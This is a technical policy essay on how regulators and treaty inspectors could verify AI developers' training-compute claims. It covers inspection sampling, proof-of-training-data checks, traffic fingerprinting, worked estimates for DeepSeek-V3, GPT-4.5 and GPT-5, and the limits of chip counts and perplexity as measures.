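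Smaller runs are much harder to catch. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would take 24,300 inspections a year, compared with 60 for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The number of inspections needed also depends on how fast the chips work. At 40% utilisation, the run in the example would use two and a half times as many chips, and about 310 inspections would be enough. If the operator could use 8-bit arithmetic at full speed, the run would use half as many chips as in the example, and the number of inspections would rise to about 1,540.

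An operator who uses fewer chips for longer is only slightly less likely to be detected, because the run goes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that the chance of detection falls by less than 5%, even for a run 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

### Why the guarantee starts at twice the threshold

If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, a snapshot from a run that has used 6 × 10^24 FLOP does not prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. Only snapshots saved after the run crosses the limit are evidence of a violation. A run that stops just above the limit spends very little time above it, so its chips will probably save few or no snapshots then.

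Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. Such a run performs another H operations after crossing the threshold, which gives the chips time to save snapshots. The 365 days in the example is how long these additional H operations take.

A verifier who wants the guarantee to start at 10^25 can set H to half that, which roughly doubles the number of inspections. Some of the snapshots would then come from runs still within the limit, so the verifier would have to find out how large each of those runs became. Shavit also argues that missing a run that exceeds the limit by less than a factor of two may not matter much, because models improve slowly as training compute grows. That is reasonable for a treaty about dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't help a regulator whose legal duties begin at exactly 10^25.

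### A worldwide inspectorate

Several companies, perhaps on their government's orders, could each contribute a few chips to one training run. To detect this, Shavit would have an international verifier sample the world's chips as if they had a single owner. He assumed a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

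What counts in this calculation is the total computing capacity, not the number of chips. Faster chips mean fewer chips in the world's stock, but also fewer in the prohibited run. Shavit's assumed stock was equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate for January 2026 was about half that, more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which gives:

| Threshold | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
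| 10^24 FLOP | 1.15 million | 1,150 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 115,000 | 115 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11,500 | 12 |

These numbers rise in proportion to the stock of chips, which has grown since January. If the stock has doubled, the figure for 10^25 is already about what Shavit predicted. The 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would need at least four times as many inspectors as the nuclear agency has. Staffing therefore looks manageable for the higher thresholds, provided that the verifier knows where all the chips are and that they all save snapshots.

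### Checking a record without repeating the run

The surest way to test a training record is to repeat the run, but that takes as much computation as the original. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out that a government repeating every run would need as much computation as all AI developers combined.

A cheaper approach is to re-run only parts of the training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) described a scheme in which the verifier checks some of the steps between saved checkpoints, accepting less certainty in exchange for a lower cost. In 2021 Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, a similar method for showing who had trained a model. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues measure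 the difference as:

error = distance between the re-run and declared checkpoints ÷ average distance the weights moved in the two versions

The segment passes if the error is below a set tolerance. Researchers later found that the evidence in early proof-of-learning schemes could be forged.

The compute needed to check a training record depends on how much of the record might be false, and the arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. If a record has 1,000 segments of equal length and 10% are false, a verifier needs about 3% of the original training compute to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. If only 1% are false, the verifier needs about a quarter. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the compute needed to check each segment, but a single checkpoint can take up terabytes.

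Compute verification also has to withstand a more capable opponent than proof-of-learning was designed for. The operator knows the true record, and a state might use more computation to produce a false one than the training itself took. Choi and colleagues designed proof-of-training-data for such an opponent. It adds two tests that take little enough computation to run on every segment.

One test makes it hard to substitute a different dataset afterwards. The operator computes a random seed from a hash of all the training data, and this seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data would change the whole order, so the order would no longer match the checkpoints.

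The other test uses the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. Loss is the usual measure of prediction error, so the verifier calculates:

memorisation = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on the training example

This value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example. If the jump is missing or comes at a different checkpoint, the verifier re-runs that segment.

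Testing 1% of the examples in this way, and checking the seed, takes about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any segments the verifier re-runs. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, that is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about four days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Shavit thinks operators would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, so 1.3% is probably acceptable.

The evidence for this method comes from small models. The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and others used published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but weaker near the end of training. Choi and colleagues don't claim that their method is provably secure, and it can miss small amounts of undeclared data. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates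 that data during training, so the operator can't hash it in advance. This gap matters more now that reinforcement learning can account for a large part of a model's training compute.

### Keeping the record secret

All these methods require someone to see the operator's data, code and weights. Shavit proposes running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The operator first gives the verifier only hashes of its record. The verifier then chooses which segments to test, and the operator loads the real files into the cluster. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, re-runs the segments and reports only whether they passed.

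*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using such a cluster for "compute accounting". The operator records everything its chips did, the verifier re-runs a sample of that work, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. The paper calls the trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle make the cluster unnecessary. It shows cryptographically that someone carried out a computation correctly, and reveals nothing else about the data. The operator would produce the proof and the verifier would check it without seeing the model. In 2023, Shavit considered such techniques too slow for training large models, as did Choi and colleagues. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites progress in three newer systems, zkDL, Kaizen and zkLLM, but explains that training is harder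 to prove than inference because the proof must also cover how each step changes the weights. The paper's own method is for fine-tuning, which usually takes far less computation than training a model from scratch.

### Why two chips give different results

Re-running a segment rarely reproduces the weights exactly, even if the operator is honest. Chips round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

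Different chips add numbers in different orders, which can change the result. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes an operation that gives 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. Such differences can build up over a training run and lead to different weights. The verifier therefore has to allow some error, which means that small false statements could also pass.

The problem is easier if the verifier has the same equipment. According to *DiFR* (2025), inference can be made to give identical results on fixed hardware and software, but a verifier dealing with several types of chip still needs a statistical tolerance.

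Exact agreement across different chips is possible, but it involves trade-offs. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter language model that the company Gensyn trained on 48 H100s. Anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 training steps on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get the same result to the last bit. Gensyn achieved this by fixing the order of every sum, the order of the data and the source of every random number.

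Standard software processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second as this method on the same 48 chips. Gensyn's utilisation was about 5%, low enough that a verifier comparing chip-hours with model size would ask for an explanation. A developer using this method for a run of 10^25 FLOP might need 35 million H100-hours instead of 7 million.

Checking is slow too. A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, so one H100 would need about 20 minutes to repeat it and roughly three years to repeat the whole run. Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps.

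These are the company's own measurements, and they depend on its proprietary software, which a rival state would want to examine. The run was also less than 1/2,000 the size of the European threshold.

### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a design that needs no new firmware on the AI chips. A device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world would hash all the data going in and out. The verifier would receive only the hashes and record when each one arrived. Passive splitters would copy the light in the optical fibres so that both sides could check what the device sends without having to trust a processor that the other controls.

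The hashes commit the operator to one version of events, and it has to store all the data behind them for as long as the agreement requires. When the verifier picks a hash, the operator has to identify the prompts and answers it covers, send them to a secure facility and show that re-running the model gives the same answers. If 0.1% of the records are false, the verifier has a 96% chance of finding at least one with 3,200 random checks.

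Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster serving a chatbot would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. More efficient storage could reduce the volume by orders of magnitude.

The design leaves several things unproved:

- **Work that stays inside the cluster.** The device makes it harder to get results out, but doesn't detect the computation behind them. A training run can go on for months with little outside traffic, so the hashes might show nothing unusual until the operator tried to move the finished model. Other sensors would have to account for the chips' time.
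- **Small differences in the answers.** If a re-run doesn't match exactly, the verifier has to allow some variation, and that variation could carry hidden information. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.
- **Other ways out of the building.** The design assumes that the device is on the only route out, so someone has to monitor the site for other connections.
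- **Whether the declared work was allowed.** A match shows that the operator described its work accurately, but deciding whether that work complied with the rules is a separate task.

Exact re-runs would stop most of the leak. Cankaya and colleagues cite software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that makes inference repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. This software would add far less computing overhead than Gensyn's approach if the verifier can use the same type of chip as the operator.

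Nobody has yet built or tested the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Which parts exist today

Shavit's framework needs many parts to work together, and they are at very different stages:

| Part | Current state |
|---|---|
| Random physical inspection | Possible wherever inspectors have access |
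| Complete list of chips and owners | Proposed |
| Signed firmware | On sale, but not secure against a state |
| Firmware that saves weight snapshots | Proposed |
| Checkpoints for the training record | Developers already save them for their own use |
| Tests for false records | Tried on small models |
| Exact replay on different chips | Working for one small model |
| Cluster that both sides trust | Proposed |
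| Traffic fingerprinting | Design only |

The missing firmware is the most serious gap, because an inspector can't connect a chip to a training record without snapshots. A software update might be enough for some chips, but Shavit expected many chips already sold to lack the necessary security features, and the stock of chips is much larger now than in 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists memory snapshots among the possible uses of FlexHEG, the sealed guarantee processor. The paper estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready in under two years and added to existing chips, but FlexHEG was still only a design in April 2026.

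Operators could start on the records before the hardware is ready. Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of the training records for their large runs now and help one another test them. A company that did so couldn't later change its record of a run without being detected, but it could still leave a run out.

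## What chip counts cannot show about a model's training

Without complete training records, a verifier has to reason from chips and hours, and the same number of chip-hours fits many different histories. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, but the legal consequences depend on how the operator divided the time:

| How the operator used the chips | Largest model trained | Thresholds crossed |
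|---|---|---|
| One training run | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | European and American |
| Thirty equal runs | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | European, by each of the thirty models |
| One run with 7% of the operations, the rest on experiments and users | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | European |
| Only answering users | None | None |

To choose between these histories, the verifier would need to know when each run began and ended and what else the chips did, which even an exact chip count wouldn't show.

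### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually full figures for its V3 language model, so anyone can test them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model formula gives:

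6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At the full 16-bit speed of an H100, the declared chip-hours would yield:

2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The implied utilisation is 35%, which is normal. However, DeepSeek trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and if the H800 is too, the implied utilisation falls to 17%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a lower 8-bit speed for the H800, which gives 23%. They assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training on H800s, because the chip's memory and connections are slower than the H100's. DeepSeek's claim is plausible on any of these figures.

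The check is weaker than it looks because most of the inputs come from DeepSeek. Outsiders can count the parameters, since the company released the model's weights, but they can't count the tokens or the chip-hours. If both were really three times the declared figures, the implied utilisation would still be 35%, but the model would have used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold for systemic risk. Even the declared chip-hours don't rule out crossing that threshold, since they would allow 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at full 8-bit speed.

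Much of the public argument about V3 was about what it cost to train and how many chips DeepSeek had. The technical report puts this cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each, including the shorter stages after pre-training. Commentators replied that DeepSeek had far more than 2,048 chips, and an unconfirmed figure of about 50,000 circulated widely.

Both claims could be true. A fleet of 50,000 chips would have provided 65 million chip-hours during the 54 days of pre-training, and V3 would have used 4% of them. The technical report also states that its cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

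The arithmetic therefore shows only that a cluster of 2,048 H800s could have trained a model of this size on this much text in under two months, so nobody needs to assume hidden chips to explain the result. It doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek had, how much it spent on the work leading up to V3, or whether it reported its hours accurately. An investor asking what it costs to develop such a model needs to know the total spending. A regulator applying a threshold to one model needs to know the chip-hours that went into it, and a treaty inspector looking for undeclared runs needs to know what the other 96% of the fleet was doing.

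### How developers divide their compute

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors, then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025:

| Use of compute in 2024 | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| Answering users | $1.8 billion |
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion |
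| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | About $4.5 billion |

Final runs took about 7% of the total, as shown in the table at the start of this section. These numbers are rough. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so they included a forecast for the last quarter. They also listed $1 billion of research compute as one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. A four-year spread would add another $2 billion to the research total and make the share of final runs smaller. The inference figure probably omits Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

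A verifier who confirmed all of those final runs would have accounted for only a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute. At $2 per H100-hour, the other $4.5 billion would pay for 2.25 billion chip-hours. Even at 10% utilisation, those chip-hours would provide 8 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times the American threshold. There is no reason to think OpenAI hid a large run there, but chip-hours alone couldn't rule it out.

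Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of the models each company had released and converted it into dollars, using assumed ranges for utilisation and rental prices:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
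| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%. All three figures also measure spending, not operations. Chips do less useful work per hour in experiments than in a final run, because they wait between jobs and some jobs fail, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

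If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern and V3 had been its only release in a year, the $5.6 million run would imply $25 million to $58 million of R&D compute. This is only an illustration of how a cheap final run can come from a much more expensive programme.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

A developer that adds chips doesn't necessarily train a larger model. Earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

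OpenAI hasn't published a figure for either model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6 × 10^26. A forum comment in *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts GPT-4.5 at 100 to 200 times the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. That would be 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which overlaps the upper part of the range from Epoch AI's figures.

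*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) begins its explanation with post-training, the later stage that teaches a pre-trained model to follow instructions and solve problems. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason step by step then made post-training so much more productive that a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In the article's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

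OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training material and the compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. A verifier who saw the fleet grow and assumed that the next flagship model used more training compute would have been wrong.

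### Estimates for closed models in 2026

Outsiders have made estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, but none is precise enough to test a declaration. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reported that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on 100,000 chips in Abilene, Texas, over 90 to 120 days. It gave a cost of $500 million to $1 billion but no number of operations. At 40% utilisation, the reported chips and time would give:

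| Assumed chip and number format | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| A chip 2.5 times as fast, such as the B300, 16-bit | 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP |
| The same faster chip, 8-bit | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

All six results are above the American threshold, so the press report, if accurate, would be enough to decide whether that threshold applies. But the highest result is nearly seven times the lowest, so a false figure could easily fall within that range.

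*My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, informally estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud each took about 10^27 FLOP to train. It starts from the 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity that each company had in late 2025 and assumes that 300 megawatts of it went to one training run for three months. The estimate is directly proportional to the share of capacity assumed for the run, which outsiders can't observe.

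Another method estimates training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then reads off the compute that would normally produce a closed model's score. It used this approach to estimate, with low precision, that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The method assumes that the closed model's training was about as efficient as that of the models used to fit the curve. For a model like GPT-5, whose developer had just found a more efficient way to train, a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the compute.

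Knowing a developer's total capacity is less useful each year for working out what training it has done. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including those used for research, training and serving users. At 40% utilisation, the whole fleet could perform 10^26 operations in 41 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total doesn't show how much went into training.

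Developers may also use sites they do not own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that SpaceX now rents part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the explorer therefore estimates the compute each developer uses separately from the compute that developer owns. A verifier would have to divide a shared site's chip-hours between companies before dividing any one company's share between models.

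### Weights and training data from other models

A model's training can take much more compute than its current operator's chips performed. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V3 and continue training them. A developer that added 10^23 FLOP would need about 70,000 H100-hours, or three days on 1,000 chips. The resulting model's total training compute would be 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the developer's own records would cover only 3% of that.

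European rules count the earlier training when a provider builds on existing weights, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a separate, lower limit for such work. Applying either rule requires knowing where the weights came from. A verifier could compare the new model with published weights, but there may be no public copy of weights that one company sold privately to another or that someone stole. Shavit's requirement that every training record begin with random weights would reveal that earlier training was missing from the record, but only for runs the verifier inspects.

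A developer can also learn from a model without having its weights. In distillation, one model trains on another's outputs and gains some of the abilities of a model that may have taken far more computation to train. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 series of reasoning models to improve V3's reasoning, and all of V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, about two and a half hours on the cluster.

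The two models also depend on each other. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. An early R1 model presumably benefited from V3's pre-training and then helped to train the released version of V3. A regulator would have to decide how much of that work to count towards each model, and a list of chip-hours wouldn't help.

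The outputs may come from a competitor's model. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. If each exchange were 2,000 tokens long, training a model the size of V3 on all of them would take 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP by the model formula, or about 4,000 H100-hours, which is tiny compared with pre-training. The computation that produced the answers ran on Anthropic's side, so the best evidence of distillation is in the account records of the company that supplied the answers.

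Distillation is harder to detect from the finished model. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web. They also expected that companies learning from the leaders would need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so how a company divides its spending isn't a reliable sign of distillation either.

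Neither practice is necessarily improper. Developers routinely build on open weights and distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But both practices make verification harder, because a limit on training compute applies to a model's history, while an inspection covers a particular set of chips.

### Training across sites, providers and time

Some training runs already use more than one cluster. *GPT 4.5* quotes a discussion in which Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explained that the company split GPT-4.5's training between several clusters because no single one could provide enough compute. The estimate of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for GPT-4.5 is based mainly on one Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and could be too low if some of the clusters were elsewhere. Tootoonchian didn't say how far apart the clusters were, so they may have been in neighbouring buildings.

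The main obstacle to spreading a run over long distances is communication. In ordinary training, the sites must exchange their results at every step. For a model with 671 billion parameters at two bytes each, each exchange involves about 1.3 terabytes. Sending that much over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about 107 seconds, while a training step often takes only seconds. If the sites combine their work every 100 steps instead, the average communication time falls to about one second per step, but the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the model may learn less from the same computation.

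If the estimate above is right, GPT-4.5 shows that a developer can train across clusters with more than 10^26 FLOP. It doesn't show that a run of that size would work over ordinary internet connections or between unrelated cloud providers. Leading developers still seem to prefer a single site when they can get one. Infobae places the whole Astra run in Abilene and reports Nvidia's forecast that the next model will use 400,000 chips, enough to fill the complex.

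When a training run is spread over several providers, no single provider's records show its full size. If four providers each supply a quarter of a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, each records only 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold. Ansari found that none of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to detect developers avoiding thresholds by splitting runs this way, or by distillation or fine-tuning. All three relied on figures from the developers. He also notes that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when the work is divided between providers.

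Training can also be spread over time. A cluster of 2,048 H100s performs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If one run continues for two such periods, the model passes 10^25 FLOP even though neither period's total does. Developers often train an existing model further months after its first release, perhaps on different chips. To apply a cumulative threshold, a verifier has to track the model across all of these records.

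### Does training compute still track capability?

Measuring training compute is worthwhile only if it helps indicate what a model can do. Erben and colleagues argue that compute is still the best available measure for deciding early which models to examine. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. Because compute is expensive, rules based on it mostly affect the richest companies.

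They also concede that the relationship has weakened. Much of the recent progress has come from post-training, synthetic data and inference-time computation, in which a finished model runs for longer on each question. None of these needs a large increase in pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training for OpenAI's first reasoning models took only 1% to 30% as much compute as training the underlying models. Computation used to answer users doesn't count as training, so a model can become more capable in use while its official training total stays the same.

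DeepSeek-V3's developers reported benchmark results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. V3 used about a third of the lower figure, so the two models would be on opposite sides of the European threshold despite their similar scores. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip are also a year or less behind the leading ones, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Some of these small models may owe their abilities to distillation from larger ones, so developers could not necessarily have produced them on a small budget from the start.

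These examples are a bigger problem for a treaty than for a regulator. A treaty that bans training runs above a fixed limit is meant to prevent dangerous capabilities, and each gain in efficiency brings those capabilities closer to the permitted range. A regulator can use the threshold simply to choose which models to examine more closely. Erben and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The AI Act also has other criteria for systemic risk, including benchmark results and how widely people use a model, so the Commission can identify a model like V3 without relying on compute.

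Even a threshold used only as a filter has to be adjusted over time. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues favoured raising the European figure to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed that level by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. On the middle projection, the higher threshold would already select more models than intended. Epoch AI counted all versions post-trained from one base model as a single model, so a regulator who counted each version separately would have a longer list.

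On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token in text that it hasn't trained on. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. Pachocki says models below 0.8 have shown major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not to cross them until they can monitor their models better.

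Perplexity would reflect improvements in pre-training methods that a count of operations misses. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes this faster fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automated research. Counting OpenAI's chips would have shown an outsider the investment in compute but not the results of the research.

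As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the new measure barely distinguishes GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training. Scores are also hard to compare between companies that divide text into tokens differently or train on different data, a drawback Pachocki acknowledges in a list quoted in Mint's *Explained*. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, with the same tokens, and reported a score of 0.819.

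Perplexity would also be harder for an adversary to check than compute. A verifier would need the model as it was after pre-training, along with test text that the developer had certainly never used. A regulator with access to the model might manage that, but would still depend on the developer to hand over the right version. A rival government that can't get inside the building could not measure perplexity, but it could estimate how many chips the building holds. Perplexity is also unknown until training is under way, while a planned run's compute can be estimated from the chips set aside for it.

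## Combining the checks: a regulator and a treaty inspector

Each check covers only part of a compute claim, so a verifier would need to combine several. In a hypothetical example, an operator reports that it ran 100,000 H100s for 90 days, using 30% of the chip time for a training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the other 70% for inference.

### One declaration, every check

At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 2.3 × 10^26 operations in the chip time declared as training. The declaration therefore implies about 35% utilisation, which is normal, and nothing in it looks wrong.

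Suppose the operator secretly used a tenth of the chips declared for inference to train another model. At 40% utilisation, those 7,000 chips would perform about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the 90 days, more than twice the European threshold for systemic risk. If the operator put that computation into the declared model instead, the model's total would be just over 10^26 FLOP, enough to cross the American threshold too.

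| Check | Would it find the hidden training? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing chip-hours with model size | No | It tests only the declared run |
| Counting and locating chips | No | All 100,000 are where they should be |
| Satellite images and permits | No | The site looks the same from outside |
| Cloud provider's records | Possibly | They could show 7,000 linked chips, if the operator rents them |
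| Total energy | No | The hidden work is under 3% of the chips' capacity |
| Training rhythm at the site's meter | Probably not | The declared run has a rhythm of its own |
| Current probes on inference chips | Probably | With 29 random probes, there is a 95% chance that one is on a chip in training |
| Network taps (devices that record traffic) between servers | Probably | The 7,000 chips have to exchange results |
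| Memory snapshots | Yes, if chips could save them | The weights would match no declared model |
| Staff reports | Possibly | Someone has to know and be willing to talk |

The energy check narrowly misses the hidden work, which equals 2.8% of what the chips could have done at full speed. The tightest bound that Kimpson and colleagues calculated, from measurements on older chips, left 3.0% unexplained. Probes would do better, but at the false-alarm rate they measured on one chip, 29 probes would raise about 80 false alarms a day, so the verifier would have to look for a probe that stayed in alarm for days.

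Even the chip time declared as training could hide a second run. If the declared run achieved 40% utilisation instead of 35%, it needed only 56 million of its 65 million chip-hours. The rest would be enough for another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Compute accounting would deal with both problems, but only if the operator could explain nearly all of its chip time. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million chip-hours, roughly 3% of the operator's total, so the operator would have to account for about 97% of its chip time. If the verifier assumes full 8-bit speed, that share rises to more than 99%. Demand for inference varies through the day, so even an honest operator might struggle to explain that much of its chip time.

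Another approach is to make the inference chips unsuitable for a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests grouping chips into sets of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry text to users but not the much larger data exchanges that training requires. One set could perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, so the hidden run would need 55 sets working together. But developers are learning to train over slow links, which weakens this approach. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

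### What an alarm is worth

A test that rarely makes mistakes can still accuse mostly honest operators if cheating is rare. Suppose that one cluster in 200 cheats and that a test catches 87% of the cheats, the share of the best-disguised runs that Kimpson and colleagues' simulated site meter caught in a day. Among 20,000 clusters, 100 would be cheating:

| | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
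| Cheating clusters flagged | 87 | 87 |
| Honest clusters flagged | 20 | 199 |
| Chance that a flagged cluster is cheating | 81% | 30% |

The general formula is:

chance of guilt = (b × d) ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the share of clusters that cheat, d is the share of cheats the test catches, and f is the false-alarm rate.

Kimpson and colleagues' test is designed to achieve the lower rate, but other work with regular cycles also triggers it. If one honest cluster in a hundred did such work, the false-alarm rate would be about 1%, and most flagged clusters would be honest.

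Nobody knows the value of b, and two rival governments would probably disagree about it. They could then draw different conclusions from the same alarm, even if both reasoned correctly. With 1% false alarms, a government that thinks one cluster in 20 cheats should be 82% sure that a flagged cluster is cheating, while one that thinks the figure is one in 2,000 should be only 4% sure.

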